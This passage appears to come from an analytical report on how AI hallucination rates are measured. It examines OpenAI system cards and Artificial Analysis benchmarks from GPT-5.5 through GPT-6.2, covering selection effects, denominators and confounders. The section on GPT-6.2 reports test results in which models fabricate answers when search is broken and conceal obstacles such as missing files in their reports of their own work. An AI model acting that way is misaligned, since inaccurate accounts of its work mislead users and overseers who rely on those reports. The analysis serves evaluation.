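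These are relative changes, so the first could mean a fall from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to 0.95%. Shorter answers could also explain part of that fall, because OpenAI describes the new model's answers as tighter, and "fewer claims" may refer to a count rather than a share. If an answer shrinks from 20 claims to 14 and a tenth of its claims are still wrong, it contains 30% fewer wrong claims but is no more reliable.

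OpenAI's own health tests suggest that length is not the main reason, at least in medicine, because the newer model wrote longer answers. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card from August, GPT-5.5 Instant's answers average 1,922 characters on the HealthBench test, compared with 1,724 for GPT-5.3 Instant. On a version for clinicians, the averages are 2,775 and 2,285.

The August card covers the next default models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, and describes the tests in more detail. The first set of prompts represents ordinary ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts, the second comes from conversations that users flagged, and the third contains difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A language model with web access checks the responses for errors, and OpenAI reports both the share of claims that are wrong and the share of responses with at least one error.

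Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. Luna's were more than 60% lower on the high-stakes set and about 30% lower on the other two. Luna is smaller than GPT-5.5 Instant, so its gains are unlikely to come from having memorised more facts.

Multiplying the May and August results is valid only if OpenAI used the same prompts, grader and version of GPT-5.5 Instant in both comparisons. If it did, errors on high-stakes prompts fell by 81% in about five months (0.475 × 0.4 = 0.19). However, GPT-5.5 Instant received updates in May and June. OpenAI also warns against comparing safety scores across system cards because graders and datasets change, and the same reasoning applies to these results.

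### Conversations that users flagged

A test made of flagged conversations with an older model consists of errors that bothered real people, but it favours newer models. Suppose two models each get 100 of the same 1,000 questions wrong, including 50 that both get wrong. If users flag the older model's 100 failures and the developer turns them into a test, the older model gets all 100 wrong and the newer one gets 50 wrong. The newer model appears to have halved the error rate, although the two are equally accurate. A test built from the newer model's failures would give the opposite result.

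The effect of this selection depends on which models made the mistakes in the set, and OpenAI says only that they come from "prior models". The results suggest that selection isn't the main reason for the recent gains. If it were, flagged conversations should show the largest improvement, but GPT-5.5 Instant improved less on them than on high-stakes prompts, and GPT-5.6 Sol improved by about as much on them as on the other two sets.

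Users can also flag only the errors they notice. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, RLHF made wrong answers harder for people to spot, so a model could do well on flagged conversations while making more errors that nobody reports.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, measures whether responses in flagged conversations contain any factual error and whether they repeat the specific error the user reported. OpenAI found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the reported ones, especially at settings that allow very little reasoning. The second measure is more vulnerable to the selection problem, because a different model would often make a different mistake even if it were no better.

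OpenAI warns that the rates on this test "should not be interpreted as hallucination rates observed in production". The test uses prompts chosen because an earlier model failed on them, so absolute rates are much higher than in ordinary traffic. It can still show whether one model does better than another in known problem areas.

OpenAI repeated the flagged-conversation test in October, in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra.

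In its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark" and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 12.2%. The ratio of these scores is 2.9, which roughly matches the post's statement that Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misdescribe its own capabilities. The benchmark therefore appears to measure false claims about what the model can do, such as claiming to have access to a tool, rather than false claims about the world.

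### The fall from 92% to 51%

A report from outside OpenAI, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), found that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for Astra, with both models at maximum reasoning effort. That drop is the most dramatic in the series. Accuracy rose by four percentage points.

Like the Beam report, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* counts wrong answers as a share of all replies that are not right, including partly right answers and abstentions. Sol's rate of 92% therefore means that it nearly always guessed when it lacked the right answer, not that 92% of all its replies were wrong. A model that gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 46 wrong and abstains on four would also have a rate of 46/50, or 92%.

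The test's net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for abstaining, helps in estimating the missing numbers. In September, Artificial Analysis listed a net score of 44 for Astra at high effort and 43 at the next level up. If the score at maximum effort was also about 43, a hallucination rate of 51% implies an accuracy of about 62%, and Sol's accuracy would then be about 58%. That is plausible, since Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-5.5 led the same test in April with 57% accuracy. The table also includes two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable, with figures calculated directly from their published accuracy and net scores.

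| Model, at maximum effort | Right | Wrong | Partly right or abstains | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (estimate) | 58% | 39% | 3% | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra (estimate) | 62% | 19% | 19% | 51% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, on v1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

Astra's wrong answers fell by about half as a share of all questions, so the improvement is not caused by the choice of denominator. Only about four points of that 20-point drop came from answering more questions correctly. The other 16 came from abstaining or answering partially instead of guessing. If Astra's net score at maximum effort was 40 instead of 43, these estimates would change by only a point or two.

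Wrong answers also halved between Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, but the share of abstentions and partial answers stayed at 9%, so all of the improvement came from additional right answers. The real gain is probably larger, because Artificial Analysis had removed the easiest questions in between, which lowered most models' scores. OpenAI and Anthropic halved wrong answers on nearly the same test within a few months of each other, but OpenAI did so mostly by making its model more cautious. RLHF can help with caution but is a much less likely source of Anthropic's 12-point gain in recall.

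The comparison also shows that a low hallucination rate is not enough to judge a model by. Fable 5.2 has the highest net score on the test but a hallucination rate of 57%. In September, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. It has only about a billion parameters and must have declined almost every question it would otherwise have got wrong.

Net scores have risen quickly across the industry. When Artificial Analysis introduced the test in late 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that the best of them, from Google, scored 13. About a year later, Fable 5.2 scored 67.

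### GPT-5.6 Sol on two tests

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol made about 60% fewer errors than the model it replaced. A month later, Artificial Analysis gave Sol a hallucination rate of 92%, which does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's figure.

They probably tested different versions. OpenAI released one version of Sol in July for its coding and work products and another in August for ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and notes in a footnote to Astra's launch post that the two differ slightly. Outside testers generally use the version that OpenAI sells to developers. OpenAI ran the August card's safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings because most people use those, while the 92% was measured at maximum effort. The questions also differ. AA-Omniscience tests recall of specialised facts in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and a model scores badly if it guesses when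 it can't recall the answer. In a ChatGPT conversation, the same model may be able to look the fact up, or the user may ask for something it knows.

### The increase in GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. According to 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for its successor. The new Sol's rate was 55%. (The older Astra's rate differs slightly from September's 51% because Artificial Analysis had changed the questions.)

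The increase does not prove that GPT-6.2 Astra gave more wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks its accuracy on the test second only to Fable 5.2's, and a model that gets more questions right has fewer left on which to guess. If the older Astra got 60% of the questions right, its hallucination rate of 50% means it got 20% wrong. With a rate of 59%, the newer model would also get 20% wrong at 66% accuracy, and fewer at higher accuracy. The new model is more likely to guess when it lacks the answer, but whether users see more false answers depends on how much its accuracy rose.

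OpenAI's own tests suggest that GPT-6.2 Astra is less candid than GPT-6 Astra in some situations. One test disables the search tool on a task that needs a web search, then checks whether the model's final answer admits this. In September GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. 极客公园, citing OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), reports that fabrication with a broken search tool rose from 7.58% for GPT-6 Astra to 23.00% for GPT-6.2 Astra when developers used the model through the API. The rate at which the model concealed an obstacle, such as a missing file, rose from 11.09% to 22.28%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI acknowledging that both new models were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports.

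These tests measure honesty about the model's own work, which can get worse while answers to factual questions improve. They also use situations chosen to provoke dishonesty, so the rates do not reflect ordinary use. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT Work, its coding tool Codex and the API, but not in the ordinary chat product that hundreds of millions of people use, so most ChatGPT users had not yet used the model.

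### What changed besides the feedback

As in other comparisons between releases, many things besides the feedback changed from one model to the next, and sometimes the test changed too.

| What changed | Example | How it can affect the measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | OpenAI credits Astra partly to advances in pre-training | The model knows more facts |
| Reasoning | In August 2026 paying users got a slider for how much effort Sol uses | The model checks its answer, or talks itself into a guess |
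| Web search | GPT-5.5 Instant is better at deciding when to search | The model looks up facts it would have guessed |
| Rewards | OpenAI changed its grading during Astra's reinforcement learning | The model abstains more or less often |
| Test questions | Artificial Analysis removed the easiest ones in October 2026 | Rates change even if the model does not |
| Graders | OpenAI warns that its graders change over time | The same answer can pass one year and fail the next |

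More frequent searching alone could produce a gain as large as some of those in the series. Suppose a model makes an error in 10% of its answers when it relies on memory and in 4% when it searches. If it searches for 30% of prompts, its overall error rate is 8.2%. If the next version searches for 80% of prompts and is otherwise identical, its error rate is 5.2%, a fall of 37%. That happens to match the improvement OpenAI reported for GPT-5.5 Instant on flagged conversations, but OpenAI does not break the improvement down, so nobody outside the company can tell how much search contributed.

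Human feedback could have played a part even here, since people's ratings may have taught the model when a search is worthwhile. Verifiable rewards could also have taught it to search, because searching leads to more right answers. The two kinds of training may also have had opposite effects, for example if verifiable rewards rewarded o3 for guessing while human feedback rewarded it for admitting uncertainty.

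### What OpenAI discloses about human feedback

The system cards contain very little about how OpenAI used human feedback. In the cards for both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes part of its training data as information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". That could cover written demonstrations, rankings of answers, fact-checks or ordinary conversations. OpenAI does not say how many human judgments it collected, what it asked the trainers to reward or how much weight it gave their preferences.

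The card describes reinforcement learning as a way to teach Astra to reason, try different strategies and recognise mistakes. It also describes training in which the model works through examples of how OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour apply in realistic situations. Neither passage mentions human preferences. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* says the company trained those two models with methods similar to Astra's, and links the methods to gains in factuality and other areas. OpenAI's fullest public account of how it combines human ratings with other rewards is still the one it gave in May 2025, after the GPT-4o incident.

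The published record doesn't establish that preference training caused any of the improvements since o3. This doesn't mean OpenAI has stopped using human feedback, since companies often leave training details out of system cards.

Flagged conversations are the clearest sign that human judgment still matters. A user who reports a wrong date gives feedback that is more useful for accuracy than a thumbs-up, because it identifies a specific error. OpenAI says it uses these reports for testing. If it also trains on similar reports, some of the progress on that test would come from human feedback in a broad sense, though not necessarily from a reward model trained on people's preferences.

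No comparable series exists for bias. The August 2026 card reports tests of whether models produce hateful content, but no measure, such as BBQ, of stereotyping or unequal treatment.

Release dates are weak evidence of how quickly any kind of training works. GPT-5.2 followed GPT-5.1 by about a month, and Astra followed the August version of Sol by four weeks. OpenAI could not have collected new feedback on Sol, built a more capable model and trained it on that feedback in that time, so work on the two models must have overlapped. A user who moved from Sol to Astra in September saw a sudden change, but the training behind it had started well before Sol reached ChatGPT.
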